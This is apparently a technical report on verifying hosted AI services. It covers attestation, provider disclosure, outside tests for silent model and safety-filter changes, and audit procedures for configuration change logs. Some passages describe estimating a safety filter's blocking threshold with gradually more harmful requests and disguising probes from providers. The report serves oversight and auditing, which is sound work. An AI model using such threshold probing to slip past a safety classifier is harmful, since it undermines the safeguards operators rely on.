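To link a measurement to source code, someone has to rebuild the software and get the same hash. Ordinary builds often differ in small details such as dates, so the developers must make the build reproducible, meaning that the same source always gives the same bytes. Cohere publishes its code and builds it this way, so outsiders can check that an expected measurement corresponds to the published source.

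Few AI companies would publish a full system prompt, the rules behind a safety classifier and the code that combines them. If the chat service keeps these secret, a customer can confirm that a server matches the published hash but can't tell what was hashed. Shiina and colleagues let a trusted third party assess the code instead. Proof-of-Guardrail publishes the guardrail and keeps the agent private, which would work for the chat service only if publishing its filter didn't help people evade it.

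A public log of expected measurements is useful even when the code is secret. Apple uses one for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some AI requests from its devices, and Shiina and colleagues suggest the same for CORDE. If customers' software refuses to connect to any server whose measurement isn't in the log, the operator can't give one customer a special version without leaving a public entry. Customers could also use the log to see when a version changed, but not whether the new version had a stricter or looser filter.

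## Detecting configuration changes from outside the service

Most AI services don't give customers attestation evidence. Without it, customers, researchers and regulators have to rely on what the provider publishes and on statistical tests that compare the service's answers over time. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 50 defences for hosted models and found that customers could not adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a dishonest provider without that provider's help.

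### What providers disclose

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines how much an outsider can learn from public documents and ordinary API access. It defines a silent update as an undisclosed change that materially affects what users get. A silent update isn't necessarily drift, because the provider may have recorded it internally.

The Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions for nine companies that offer their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Another four questions apply to seven hosts, such as AWS Bedrock and Together AI, which run models from several developers. The nine companies earned 44% of the available points on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 of 37 points, and Meta lowest, with 8.

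All nine companies offer model names with a version or date, and seven publish numerical safety results. None gives an outsider a way to confirm that a response came from the system those results describe. For example, OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't specify which dated API version, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", OpenAI tested. Anthropic comes closest because its report names a fixed version, but customers still have to trust that the API serves that version with the same prompt and classifiers.

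Eight of the nine companies keep a changelog, but only two flag changes relevant to safety. Three or four (the paper gives both figures) describe changes in the behaviour of existing models. Seven of the companies also run a chatbot, and none discloses which dated model version the chatbot uses, so someone who tests the API can't assume that the results apply to the chatbot.

The host Replicate identifies each deployed version by a content hash and keeps older versions available, so an evaluator can record the hash with a test result and later request the same version. The hash identifies the package, but proving that a particular server loaded it would take something like hardware attestation. Together AI is the only one of the seven hosts that publishes the numerical precision at which it runs each model.

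Abraham and Bucknall propose "component triggers", which would require a provider to log and disclose, within a fixed period, any change to a system prompt, classifier, routing policy, tool permission or similar component. For the chat service, raising the filter's threshold from 0.60 to 0.80 would presumably count, even if no outside test could detect it. But a provider can only disclose changes it knows about, so it won't disclose the override if the on-call engineer forgets it and nobody else notices.

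The paper also proposes capability triggers and drift triggers. A capability trigger would require a new safety evaluation after a large change in abilities or refusals. A drift trigger would require updated documentation when answers to a large set of fixed prompts shift. The paper's numerical limits are only examples.

One person scored all the companies. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score but didn't score the companies independently. A zero means the search found no public evidence of a practice, so a company with a low score may still keep excellent internal records.

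*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, reached a similar conclusion after reviewing public documents from a different sample of seven model developers and six hosts. None of the 13 organizations let an outsider connect a published safety evaluation to the running service.

The ICML paper also reports four small tests of live services. One examined safety responses that redirect the user without an outright refusal. Another compared endpoints, the addresses to which customers send requests, that offered DeepSeek V3. A third compared languages within a single deployment, and the fourth repeated fixed requests over 30 days. Behaviour varied in all four tests, but they could not show what caused the variation because no public information identified the exact system behind each answer.

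### Repeating fixed requests

A probe is a fixed test request that anyone with ordinary access can send repeatedly to see whether a service's behaviour changes. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built AI Watchman, which uses more than 400 social issues to track what models refuse to discuss. They tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5, DeepSeek in English and Chinese, and OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a classifier that customers can query directly. They found evidence of policy changes, including some that the companies hadn't announced.

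An outside observer can't tell from a change in refusals which setting changed. The filter may have a new threshold, the system prompt may have a new rule, or the provider may have replaced the model. Asking the model why it refused doesn't settle which of these happened. The LessWrong forum post *the name is not the model* compares two routes for accessing a model. On one, about one refusal in ten cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that wasn't in the logged prompt. The model might have invented the rule, or a hidden layer of the service might have added it.

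#### How many probes the threshold change needs

Suppose a researcher is probing the chat service when an engineer raises the threshold from 0.60 to 0.80. A probe changes outcome only if its score is at least 0.60 but below 0.80. If a share p of possible probes falls in that band and the researcher picks n at random, then:

P(at least one changes) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a configuration change alters the responses to 2% of probes, 50 probes have only about a 64% chance of including an affected one. Reaching 95% takes 149 probes, since 1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.95. If the probes were ordinary user requests and the change affected one in a thousand of them, reaching 95% would take 2,995.

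These figures assume that the researcher can see when a request gets past the filter. But the model may then refuse the request, and the user may see much the same answer as when the filter blocked it. If the model refuses 80% of the requests that the filter newly lets through, only 0.4% of probes visibly change and the researcher needs 748 probes. A block message that looks different from the model's own refusals would avoid this problem.

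Choosing probes that score between 0.60 and 0.80 is far more efficient, because one such probe is enough in principle. If each probe has only a 50% chance of scoring in that band, five probes have a 97% chance of including at least one that does. But choosing them requires knowing the classifier's scores, which are available to the operator but usually not to outsiders.

An outsider can estimate a filter's blocking threshold by sending a series of gradually more harmful requests. Later, resending the mildest request it blocked can reveal a looser threshold, and resending the most harmful request it allowed can reveal a stricter one. The estimate is only approximate, because a small change in wording can change a request's score unpredictably.

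Even a perfectly chosen probe can detect a configuration override only if it reaches an affected server while the override is active. If the override is on one of 400 servers and requests go to servers at random, a researcher has to send the probe 1,197 times for a 95% chance of reaching that server. If the override covers every server but lasts four minutes, a probe sent once an hour has about a 7% chance of catching it.

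*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses almost the same calculation for a provider that secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model. Its estimate for the number of probes is:

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

Here ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute, q is the chance that the substitute's answer reveals the substitution, and δ is the acceptable chance of missing it. The paper tested a small model that had been quantized from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers, which saves money by storing the model's numbers less precisely. When 10% of requests went to the quantized version, a probe with unpredictable answers had q = 0.42 and needed about 72 requests. Another probe, with more predictable answers, had q = 0.06, which was too close to the false alarm rate of about 5% to be useful.

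### Comparing samples of answers

Many changes alter how often a model gives certain answers without causing an obvious failure on any single request. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats detecting such changes as a two-sample problem. The tester collects one set of answers from a reference and another from the service, then tests whether both could have come from the same distribution. The reference can be the same service at an earlier date or, if the weights are public, a copy of the model that the tester runs.

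Their best test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt match. Let m(P, P) be the average number of matches between two reference answers, m(Q, Q) the average between two answers from the service, and m(P, Q) the average between one of each. The distance between the two samples is:

distance = m(P, P) + m(Q, Q) − 2m(P, Q)

For example, if answers match at 12 positions on average within each set but at only 9 between the sets, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To check whether chance could explain this distance, the tester can mix the two sets, split them at random many times and recalculate the distance each time. If few random splits produce a distance of 6 or more, the two sets probably come from different systems.

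In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 20 to 25 prompts with an average of ten answers each. The test typically detected a real change about three times in four (median power 77.4%), with a 5% false alarm rate. The simulated changes included quantization and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit versions of the same model.

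Replacing one model with another was easier to detect. A harder version of the test that compared characters detected every swap except those between related Llama models, where its power (the chance of detecting a real difference) was about 75%. The test also detected fine-tuning (extra training on new examples) more than half the time, even after one pass through a small set of them. Training on computer code changed the model's answers to unrelated prompts based on Wikipedia enough for the test to detect.

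Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each test cost less than $1. The results are too old to describe those companies' services today, but they show that an outsider could afford this kind of test.

A positive result doesn't identify the cause. A tester who has the weights can make a 4-bit version, or add a suspected system prompt, and see which version best matches the service, but a tester of a closed model can only compare the service's current answers with its past ones. *Model Equality Testing* didn't measure how well the method detects a changed system prompt. The method should detect a prompt that alters many answers, but could easily miss one that adds a rule about a rare subject. It would also miss the chat service's threshold change if all the test prompts were harmless.

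According to *Broken on Arrival* (2026), a study of model substitution found that tests based only on a model's answers were unreliable when a provider used a quantized model or replaced the original for only some requests.

### Tracking token probabilities

A model calculates a probability for every possible next token before choosing one. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, which reveal much more than the chosen token. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x", requested one token in reply and recorded the log probabilities. They compared each token's average log probability between two periods, randomly reshuffling the values between the periods to judge whether the difference could be chance.

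In tests on deliberately altered models, monitoring log probabilities could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Checking hourly at GPT-4.1 prices would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for model equality testing. The main limitation is access, because only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter returned log probabilities.

One study monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, which customers might expect to be more stable. Of the providers asked about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, so the study could not confirm what had happened.

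In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, a follow-up for services that return only text, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) used "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are almost tied as the most probable next token. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses, to its minimum. At this setting, a small change to the model can turn a mixture of two answers to a border input into a single answer. The same change has no visible effect on a prompt with a clear favourite, because the model nearly always picks that token before and after the change.

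Researchers looked for border inputs by sending short prompts three times each and keeping those that produced different answers. They found at least one for 78% of 131 endpoints. They then monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier list for 23 days, usually with five prompts and three samples of each per day. Eight endpoints showed a lasting change. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the company redirected an older Mistral model's name to a different model. Hourly monitoring would cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint a year.

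Border inputs resemble probes chosen to score close to a filter's threshold, but they are easier to find from outside. A tester can detect a tie between tokens by repeating a prompt and seeing the output vary. If a filter's threshold is 0.60, repeating a request that scores 0.61 shows that it is near the threshold only if the classifier's score varies enough to fall below 0.60 on some attempts.

Both of Chauvin's methods can react to a changed model, system prompt, numerical precision or processor, but neither can tell these causes apart. They would almost certainly miss the chat service's override, because the letter "x" will pass the filter whether the blocking threshold is 0.60 or 0.80. A provider can also hide information the tests need. Two of the 131 endpoints hid the model's reasoning, so the researchers couldn't see the first token it produced.

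### Checking the model's internal calculations

Stronger tests use activations, the intermediate numbers a model calculates while producing an answer. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that hosted services don't normally give outsiders access to activations, so these tests need the provider's cooperation.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to detect these changes. As the model generates an answer, the provider takes the 128 largest values from the model's last layer once every 32 tokens and encodes them in a 258-byte record called a commitment. If the customer already has a copy, the provider can't later change the commitment without detection. A verifier with the same weights and prompt feeds in the completed answer, recalculates the values and compares them with the commitment. This is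 much faster than generating the answer again because the verifier can process all the tokens at once.

The comparison allows for small differences between processors. One check counts how many of the 128 values differ in their exponent, which gives a number's rough size, and accepts up to 38 differences. In tests with unchanged models and prompts, at most 28 values differed. When Ong and colleagues added an undisclosed system prompt, at least 67 differed, even when the prompt was a short instruction to praise tacos. The method also rejected every substituted model and distinguished 16-bit from 32-bit calculations.

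A failed TOPLOC check doesn't identify what changed, although the verifier can try other models or prompts until one matches. Ong and colleagues warn that small prompt edits are harder to detect and that 8-bit calculations differ only slightly from 16-bit ones. To check a closed service, the verifier would need its secret weights and system prompt, so a regulator or trusted auditor could use TOPLOC more easily than a customer.

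*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that trained a model with help from many participants' computers and used TOPLOC commitments to check their work. Verifiers could test only a random sample of batches, because participants didn't know which ones would be checked and lost rewards for invalid work. A commercial provider would have to agree to similar terms.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) identifies a more basic weakness. A provider could generate an answer with a cheap model, run the finished text through the promised model and submit valid activations. The commitment would show that the promised model had processed the text, but not that it had generated the text.

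Token-DiFR checks the tokens a model chooses. The provider and the verifier use the same random seed, so the model's choices are almost repeatable and more than 98% of tokens match exactly. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from 300 tokens. Customers can use it without the provider's help if the weights are public and the service allows a temperature of zero, which needs no shared seed. It would also detect many hidden system prompts, because the verifier's copy of the model would receive a different input.

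Neither TOPLOC nor Token-DiFR directly checks the chat service's threshold, which a separate software filter applies. If that filter lets through a request that scored 0.70, the model can process it exactly as promised and pass every check.

The table compares the tests. Its entries for prompts are partly inferences, because only *TOPLOC* measured the effect of changing one.

| Test | Access needed | Changed prompt | Changed threshold | Changed model | Changed precision | Identifies the cause? |
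|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probes | Ordinary requests | If it affects a probe | If a probe scores in the affected band | Often | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Model equality testing | Ordinary requests and a reference sample | If it affects enough answers | Only with suitable probes | Usually | Often, but weak for 16-bit against 32-bit | Only by comparison with copies of each suspected version |
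| Token-probability tracking | An API that returns log probabilities | Probably | No, with harmless prompts | Yes, including small changes | Probably | No |
| Border inputs | A visible first token and a low temperature | Probably | No, with harmless prompts | Yes, including small changes | Probably | No |
| TOPLOC | The provider's cooperation, the weights and the full prompt | Yes, though small edits are harder | No | Yes | Yes for 16-bit against 32-bit; difficult for 8-bit | Only by trying alternatives |

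### False alarms

The earlier calculation of 149 probes assumes that outcomes never change by chance. Suppose each probe has a 1% chance of giving a different outcome on any day, even with the same settings. At least one of the 149 outcomes would then change on about 78% of days, giving the researcher a false alarm.

Repeating the probes whose outcomes changed takes little effort and helps distinguish chance variation from a real change. If chance caused the new outcome, the old one will probably return on the next attempt. At the assumed 1% rate, the probability of two more unusual outcomes in a row is 1 in 10,000. A real threshold change would keep producing the new outcome until somebody reversed it. The researcher would still miss an override that ended before the second attempt, and outcomes for borderline requests may vary much more often than 1% of the time.

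Changes in server load can alter the output even at temperature zero. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which the same software answered the same prompt 1,000 times at that setting and produced 80 different outputs.

Different processors and software add to the problem. For one model that Karvonen and colleagues tested, switching to another standard program for running it caused differences about as large as storing part of its working memory in 8-bit form did. If the recorded configuration specifies the software, detecting such a switch isn't a false alarm.

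Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A daily test with a 1% false alarm rate gives between three and four a year for each service. When Chauvin and colleagues tracked log probabilities, they therefore reported a change only if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. A stricter limit reduces false alarms but misses more small changes.

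### Recognisable probes and restrictive terms

A provider that recognises a probe could hide a change by sending the request to a server with the old settings or returning a saved answer. A customer who sends the letter "x" every hour and asks for one token is easy to spot. Chauvin and colleagues argue that this concealment would risk creating inconsistencies elsewhere and would damage the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. Those risks may deter a large company, but the argument doesn't help a tester who already suspects deliberate concealment.

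Testers can make their probes harder to recognize by using several accounts, sending the probes at irregular times and mixing them with real requests. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating test sets or giving qualified outsiders access to secret ones. Rewording probes is less suitable for a threshold test, because a small edit might lower a request's score from 0.62 to 0.58 and change the outcome even though the service has not changed.

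Providers can also obstruct a test without targeting it. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter. Requests for one token stopped working there but still worked through OpenAI's own API.

Contracts may prevent testing altogether. In the Silent Updates Scorecard, six of the nine companies restricted benchmarking, either explicitly or through broad rules against developing competing products. Cohere prohibits using its service for "benchmarking or competitive purposes", although it had the highest percentage score for disclosure of the nine. Together AI, one of the hosts, has a similar restriction. In July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to its API under a clause about competing products, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

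The broader clauses in a provider's terms of service don't clearly prohibit a customer from checking whether a service has changed, but a cautious university or company may decide not to test. Probing a safety filter is especially risky because useful probes have to be close to what the provider forbids, and an automated system might suspend the researcher's account. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing by researchers and auditors who publish their methods and notify the provider. A large customer could also negotiate permission in its contract.

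### What an unchanged result can support

Outside tests can show that a service has changed, but they cannot prove that nothing changed. If 149 randomly chosen probes all give the same outcomes as before, and those outcomes don't vary by chance, the researcher can be 95% confident that any change affected no more than about 2% of the requests from which the probes were drawn. If the probes were a fair sample of the chat service's traffic, 2% would be about 1.7 million requests a day. The result also applies only to the servers, product surfaces and times tested.

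The choice of questions matters as much as their number. Tech Policy Press' *the model you audit is not the model you ship* describes compressed models that looked harmless on standard tests but produced unprompted stereotypes in about a quarter of their answers to open questions. A monitor that used only the standard tests would have missed this. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, another ICML 2026 paper, proves that tests of a model's visible answers cannot guarantee that it will remain safe after a later update. A provider that changes the model therefore can't rely on the old test results, even if they were accurate.

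When a test finds a change, the date is often its most useful result. A regulator who sees that the service began accepting borderline requests on Tuesday afternoon can ask the operator for the matching log entry. If there is one, the change was authorised, though perhaps never announced. Otherwise, the operator has to show that something other than an unrecorded setting caused it.

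## Judging whether a change log is complete

An auditor who reviews the chat service will usually start with a list of configuration changes exported from the log. Suppose the list for a 90-day period has 240 entries. The auditor picks 25 at random, finds a reviewer's approval for each and concludes that the process works. If an engineer raised the filter's threshold to 0.80 during that period without logging it, the change isn't on the list, so the auditor wouldn't find it even by checking all 240 entries.

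Financial auditors have the same problem with unrecorded sales and debts. According to *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's sampling standard for audits of US public companies, auditors can't detect omitted items by sampling recorded ones. They have to sample from a source that would include the omitted items. For example, an auditor can look for missing sales by picking shipping documents and checking that each shipment appears in the sales records.

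For the chat service, evidence that a server applied a particular configuration to a request serves the same purpose as a shipping document. The auditor starts with that evidence and looks for the log entry that authorised the configuration. Any test of completeness depends on this reverse tracing.

### Change lists as audit evidence

A list that the operator produces also needs testing. PCAOB's *AS 1105* requires auditors who rely on a company's own information to test its accuracy and completeness, or to test the company's controls over them. PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024) lists insufficient testing of the accuracy and completeness of data among the common problems in the 2021 and 2022 inspections, where it made up 17% of the deficiencies.

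Exporting a change log can leave out entries. GAO's *FISCAM* (2026), the US government's manual for auditing computer systems, tells auditors to check the parameters that management used to extract a list. If someone at the chat service exports only entries with the status "approved", the list will omit emergency changes that nobody has reviewed yet. The auditor should read the export query or, better, run it.

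The list may also come from the wrong system. Sathyanarayanan (2023), in *A Candid Look at the Shifting Landscape of Change Management for Audit*, warns that a list of tickets may not be enough, and advises auditors to find the best source for changes that reached production. A ticket list can include changes that were never made and omit changes made without a ticket. The Institute of Internal Auditors' guide *IT Change Management* includes reconciliations of production changes to authorised changes among the evidence an auditor might gather.

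An auditor needs to trace logged changes to the servers to test whether they took effect (occurrence), and trace the settings on the servers back to the log to test whether every change was recorded (completeness). The first test would reveal that an approved threshold of 0.50 never took effect because the rollout stalled, and the second would reveal the unlogged threshold of 0.80.

#### The NIST controls

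Many organisations structure this work around *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue from NIST, the US standards agency. The controls that apply most directly are CM-3 on configuration changes, CM-5 on access and CM-6 on settings. Each has numbered enhancements that add to the basic requirement.

| Control | Requirement | What to ask the chat service for |
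|---|---|---|
| CM-3 | Decide which types of change to control, review them and keep records | The list of controlled types, to compare with the inventory of routes |
| CM-3(1) | Use automation to block changes until someone approves them, and document all changes | The result of attempting an unapproved change |
| CM-3(7) | Review changes to find unauthorised ones | Past reviews, and whether they began with the log or with production |
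| CM-5 | Restrict who can make changes | Everyone who had access during the period, including temporary users |
| CM-5(1) | Automatically record the enforcement of those restrictions | The access records, to compare with the change log |
| CM-5(4) | Require two qualified people for chosen changes | The settings that need two people, and any way round the rule |
| CM-6 | Document settings, approve exceptions and monitor changes | The approved exceptions and the monitoring results |
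| CM-6(2) | Respond to unauthorised changes | Past alerts and what staff did about them |

Each organisation decides which types of change CM-3 covers, so these controls can miss changes to AI services. An operator could have a thorough process for software releases while product managers rewrite prompts on a feature-flag platform outside that process. AWS says it is a common mistake to treat prompts and guardrail settings as low-risk and skip approval for them. An auditor who finds CM-3 marked "implemented" still has to check which types of change it covers.

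### The audit procedure

#### Confirm the inventory of routes

The auditor begins with the operator's inventory of ways a setting can change and looks for missing routes. Independent lists help most. The load balancer's list shows which servers receive traffic, invoices show which suppliers the service uses, and cloud account records show who has edited something in a console. If the company pays for a flag platform that isn't in the inventory, the auditor has found a missing route.

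Access lists need a history as well as a current copy. Sathyanarayanan points out that a list of users taken on one day omits anyone who had access briefly and then lost it. A current copy of the rules that protect the repository can also miss temporary changes. An engineer who can edit those rules could set the number of required reviewers to zero, merge a change and set it back to one.

If different teams use different routes to make changes, the auditor should treat each route as a separate population. GAO allows one combined sample of changes only if the change process and its approvals are consistent across systems. For example, twenty well-documented commits are not evidence of how the on-call team uses its emergency portal.

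Suppliers' changes are harder to cover. A supplier may offer a "type 2" report, in which an independent auditor tests the supplier's controls over a period of months, while a "type 1" report covers only the design of those controls on one date. GAO warns that such a report may leave out the supplier's own subcontractors and may not address the controls that matter to the auditor relying on it. If the report on the company hosting the chat service's model covers billing and data security but not changes to the model, the auditor relying on it should state that the conclusion does not cover those changes.

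#### Obtain digests from a protected source

The auditor next needs each request's configuration digest from a source that the people who change settings can't edit. If the on-call engineers administer the machine that stores the digests, an engineer who hides an override can also delete the evidence. The PCAOB generally considers evidence more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable independent source or when the auditor obtains it directly.

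GAO describes one suitable arrangement, in which an audit module inside the client's software writes to a file that only the auditor can open. On the chat service, each server could send its digests to storage that a separate compliance team or the auditor controls. The auditor should check who can delete the stored digests and who can stop the servers from sending new ones, since stopping the servers from sending digests would be easier than editing the stored ones.

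The number of digests also has to match the number of requests. At 86.4 million requests a day, the service handles about 7.78 billion in 90 days. If the load balancer counted that many but the digest store has only 7.70 billion records, about 1% of requests, or about 76 million, have no digest. That is enough to hide more than 300 four-minute overrides applied to every server. The missing records may also be the most important ones, because whatever broke the logging may have changed the settings too.

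The auditor can't drop these requests from the calculation. PCAOB suggests asking whether the conclusion would change if all the items the auditor couldn't examine were wrong. A conclusion about every request would change, so the auditor has to find other evidence for these requests or report them as unknown.

#### Match each digest and time interval to an entry

Software can compare every digest with the log, so there is usually no reason to sample. PCAOB gives effective automation as one of the situations in which an auditor might examine a whole population. The billions of records reduce to a manageable list once the software groups them by configuration, servers and time. For the threshold, the result might look like this:

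| Configuration seen in production | Log entry | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 on all servers, days 1 to 50, apart from the changes below | Version 42, days 1 to 50 | Authorised |
| 0.80 on all servers, day 12, 02:10 to 04:10 | Emergency entry for the same two hours | Authorised; check the later review |
| 0.80 on one server, day 31, 16:20 to 16:24 | None in force | Unlogged change affecting about 600 requests |
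| 0.50 on 397 servers from day 51 | Version 43, from day 51 | Authorised |
| 0.60 on three servers from day 51 | Version 42, which has expired | Stale setting |

The change on day 31 shows why the digest alone isn't enough. It has the same digest as the emergency on day 12, so a search of the whole log would find an entry and report a match. For each request, the software has to check that the entry was in force at that moment and covered that server, because the first and last times a digest appeared don't show what was running in the hours between.

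The auditor should recompute the digests from the full text of the log entries. Otherwise, an entry could describe a threshold of 0.60 but contain the digest for 0.80, and every comparison would pass.

#### Examine gaps, clock errors and emergency changes

Clock errors will cause some mismatches. If a server's clock is two seconds fast, the server may appear to apply a new setting two seconds before its authorised time in the log. With errors of up to two seconds in either direction, a change to all 400 servers leaves at most about 4,000 requests in doubt. If all 240 changes applied to every server, at most about 960,000 requests would be in doubt, or about 0.01% of the total.

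The auditor can measure clock errors by comparing the times that a server and the load balancer recorded for the same request. The allowance should be no larger than the measured error. With a five-minute allowance, a server that kept the emergency threshold until 04:14 would pass, although authorisation for that threshold ended at 04:10. Version numbers also help because they give the order of changes without relying on a clock.

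An auditor should search for emergency changes separately. According to GAO, staff should put an emergency change through the normal review, testing and approval soon after the emergency, and administrators should periodically check the emergency logs for changes that skipped this process. An auditor can compare those logs with the incident records. If the chat service had 12 incidents in the period but only nine emergency entries, the team should explain how it resolved the other three. If the operator reports no emergency changes, GAO expects the auditor to corroborate that.

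Change logs are also likely to have gaps around restarts. GAO advises auditors to consider whether staff verify security functions during start-up, restart, shutdown and abort as well as during normal operation. A chat server that uses an old fallback prompt for 20 seconds after each restart would look correct in nearly every inspection.

The auditor has to find the cause of each remaining mismatch. The operator may legitimately approve a deviation from then on and accept its risk, but this doesn't correct the log for the time before the approval.

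#### Make an unrecorded test change

A comparison that finds no discrepancies could mean that nobody made an unlogged change, or that the comparison doesn't work. To test the comparison, the auditor can have someone make a harmless change without logging it and check whether the comparison detects it. Control CA-2(2) in NIST's catalogue supports this approach by providing for unannounced assessments, including tests in which someone plays a malicious user. The officials responsible for the system approve the methods.

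Lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.599 on one server for four minutes would be a reasonable test. It would make the filter slightly stricter for about 600 requests, so it is unlikely to affect anyone. Changing an unused description field would be safer, but the monitoring might cover that field and ignore the threshold. The small change also tests the standard form used for digests, because if the software rounds the threshold to two decimal places, 0.599 becomes 0.60 and the digest doesn't change.

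A server-side check should reject the change if it has no log entry. If the server accepts it, the unauthorised digest should appear in the protected store and an alert should reach a person. The auditor should record each result separately and how long it took, because an alert sent to an abandoned mailbox doesn't help.

The team on duty shouldn't know when the test will happen. PCAOB notes that people may work differently when someone is watching, and that an observation is evidence only about the moment it was made. But a senior manager outside the team needs to approve the test in advance and hold a sealed note of its time, route and value. The note prevents someone from later passing off a real unlogged change as part of the audit. After the test, the operator adds a log entry for it, marked as late.

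Each route needs its own test, because catching a change made through the emergency portal is no evidence that anyone would notice an edit on the flag platform. The operator can't test the supplier's routes without the supplier's help.

A few successful tests also don't show that monitoring catches nearly all unlogged changes. If it caught only 74% of them, it would still catch all ten changes in a ten-change test about 5% of the time. Ten successes out of ten therefore support a detection rate of at least 74% with 95% confidence. Supporting a rate of at least 95% with the same confidence would take 59 successes out of 59. Both figures assume that real changes resemble the test changes, which may not be true when an engineer is trying to hide one.

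### How much a sample of requests can show

Sometimes the auditor can't compare every request, perhaps because checking each one means retrieving old records and recomputing a feature flag. A random sample then gives an upper limit on the share of requests with an unauthorised configuration. As with outside probes, the chance that n random requests all miss a share u is (1 − u)ⁿ, and setting it to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

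u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Sample with no mismatch | 95% upper bound | Requests a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | about 4.9% | 4.2 million |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 86,000 |

The sample of 60 fits a convention from financial auditing. PCAOB gives 5% as an example of a tolerable deviation rate when an auditor wants high assurance from a sample of controls, and 60 results with no deviations put the upper bound just below that. But a missing approval in a financial audit doesn't necessarily mean that the accounts are wrong. In the chat service, each mismatch is a request that got an unauthorised configuration, so even one would disprove the claim that the log is complete.

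The sample must be drawn at random from the whole period. At 1,000 requests a second, 60 consecutive requests cover 0.06 seconds and 3,000 cover three seconds. Those requests might all be correct even if others that day were not.

#### Brief and narrowly targeted changes

Even when the average rate is low, a serious change may have occurred for a short time. Suppose an engineer raised the threshold on all 400 servers for four minutes during the 90 days, affecting 240,000 requests, or about 0.003% of the total. A random sample of 3,000 requests has about a 9% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 60 has about a 0.2% chance. The auditor would need to sample about 97,000 requests for a 95% chance.

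Targeted changes are even harder to detect by sampling. If a flag gave one customer an unapproved prompt for the whole period, every answer that customer received came from an unauthorised configuration, but at 100 requests a day, only 9,000 requests were affected. A sample of 3,000 requests would miss the change more than 99% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching it would require sampling about 2.6 million.

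Increasing the sample to 3,000 requests a day, or 270,000 over the period, would almost certainly catch the four-minute override but would have only about a 27% chance of catching the customer's prompt. To find changes like that one, the auditor can divide the traffic into groups, such as customers, regions and product surfaces, and sample each separately. With 100 customers, sampling 60 requests from each would take only 6,000 in total and would be certain to include the affected customer. With a million customers, this is impractical and comparing every digest is better.

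The auditor can also pick requests from risky moments, such as the hour after an incident or a stalled rollout. This may well find more problems than random sampling, but the PCAOB warns that results from deliberately chosen items can't be projected to the whole population. The auditor should therefore report these results separately from the 95% bound.

Checking everything removes sampling error but not other errors. If the digest omits the software version, a server running the wrong version would go undetected even if 7.78 billion digests matched.

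### Which claims the evidence supports

A claim about a log can be as modest as "the entries are unaltered" or as strong as "no request was served using an unlogged setting". A safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) should include only claims that the evidence supports. The table lists the narrowest claims first.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Remaining assumptions |
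|---|---|---|
| Valid signatures and an unbroken hash chain | Entries are unaltered | The signing keys are safe, and an outside copy of the newest hash would reveal deleted recent entries |
| Approvals for a random sample of entries | Most logged changes had approval | The approvals are genuine; unlogged changes are outside the claim |
| Regular polls that match the log | The servers reported authorised settings at those times | The reports are true; nothing is known about the time between polls |
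| Test changes that staff or software caught | Monitoring worked on those routes at those times | Real changes resemble the tests |
| A random sample of requests with no mismatch | The mismatch rate is probably below a stated limit | The sample is random and the digests are true and cover every relevant setting |
| Attestation of a loader that rejects unlogged settings | The attested servers started with software that enforces the log | The hardware and code are sound, and no other servers receive traffic |
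| A matching digest for every request the load balancer counted | No request reported an unlogged setting | The digests are true, they cover every relevant setting and no traffic bypasses the load balancer |
| Complete digests, an attested loader and successful tests on every route | No unlogged setting served a request | The inventory and digests omit nothing important, suppliers' records are complete and nobody altered the running software undetected |

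The strongest claim needs several kinds of evidence because each kind covers a weakness in another, and adding more of the same kind helps much less. Matching digests are of little value if the servers can report false ones, and attestation makes false reports harder. Attestation covers only the servers that produce it, so the auditor also needs the traffic count to find any others.

For the chat service, an honest conclusion might be that all 7.78 billion requests in the period had a digest, but about 26 million didn't match an entry in force. The three stale servers handled nearly all of these over the last 40 days, and the change on day 31 accounts for about 600. Up to 960,000 more fell within the allowance for clock errors. The conclusion should also state that it excludes changes inside the model supplier's systems.

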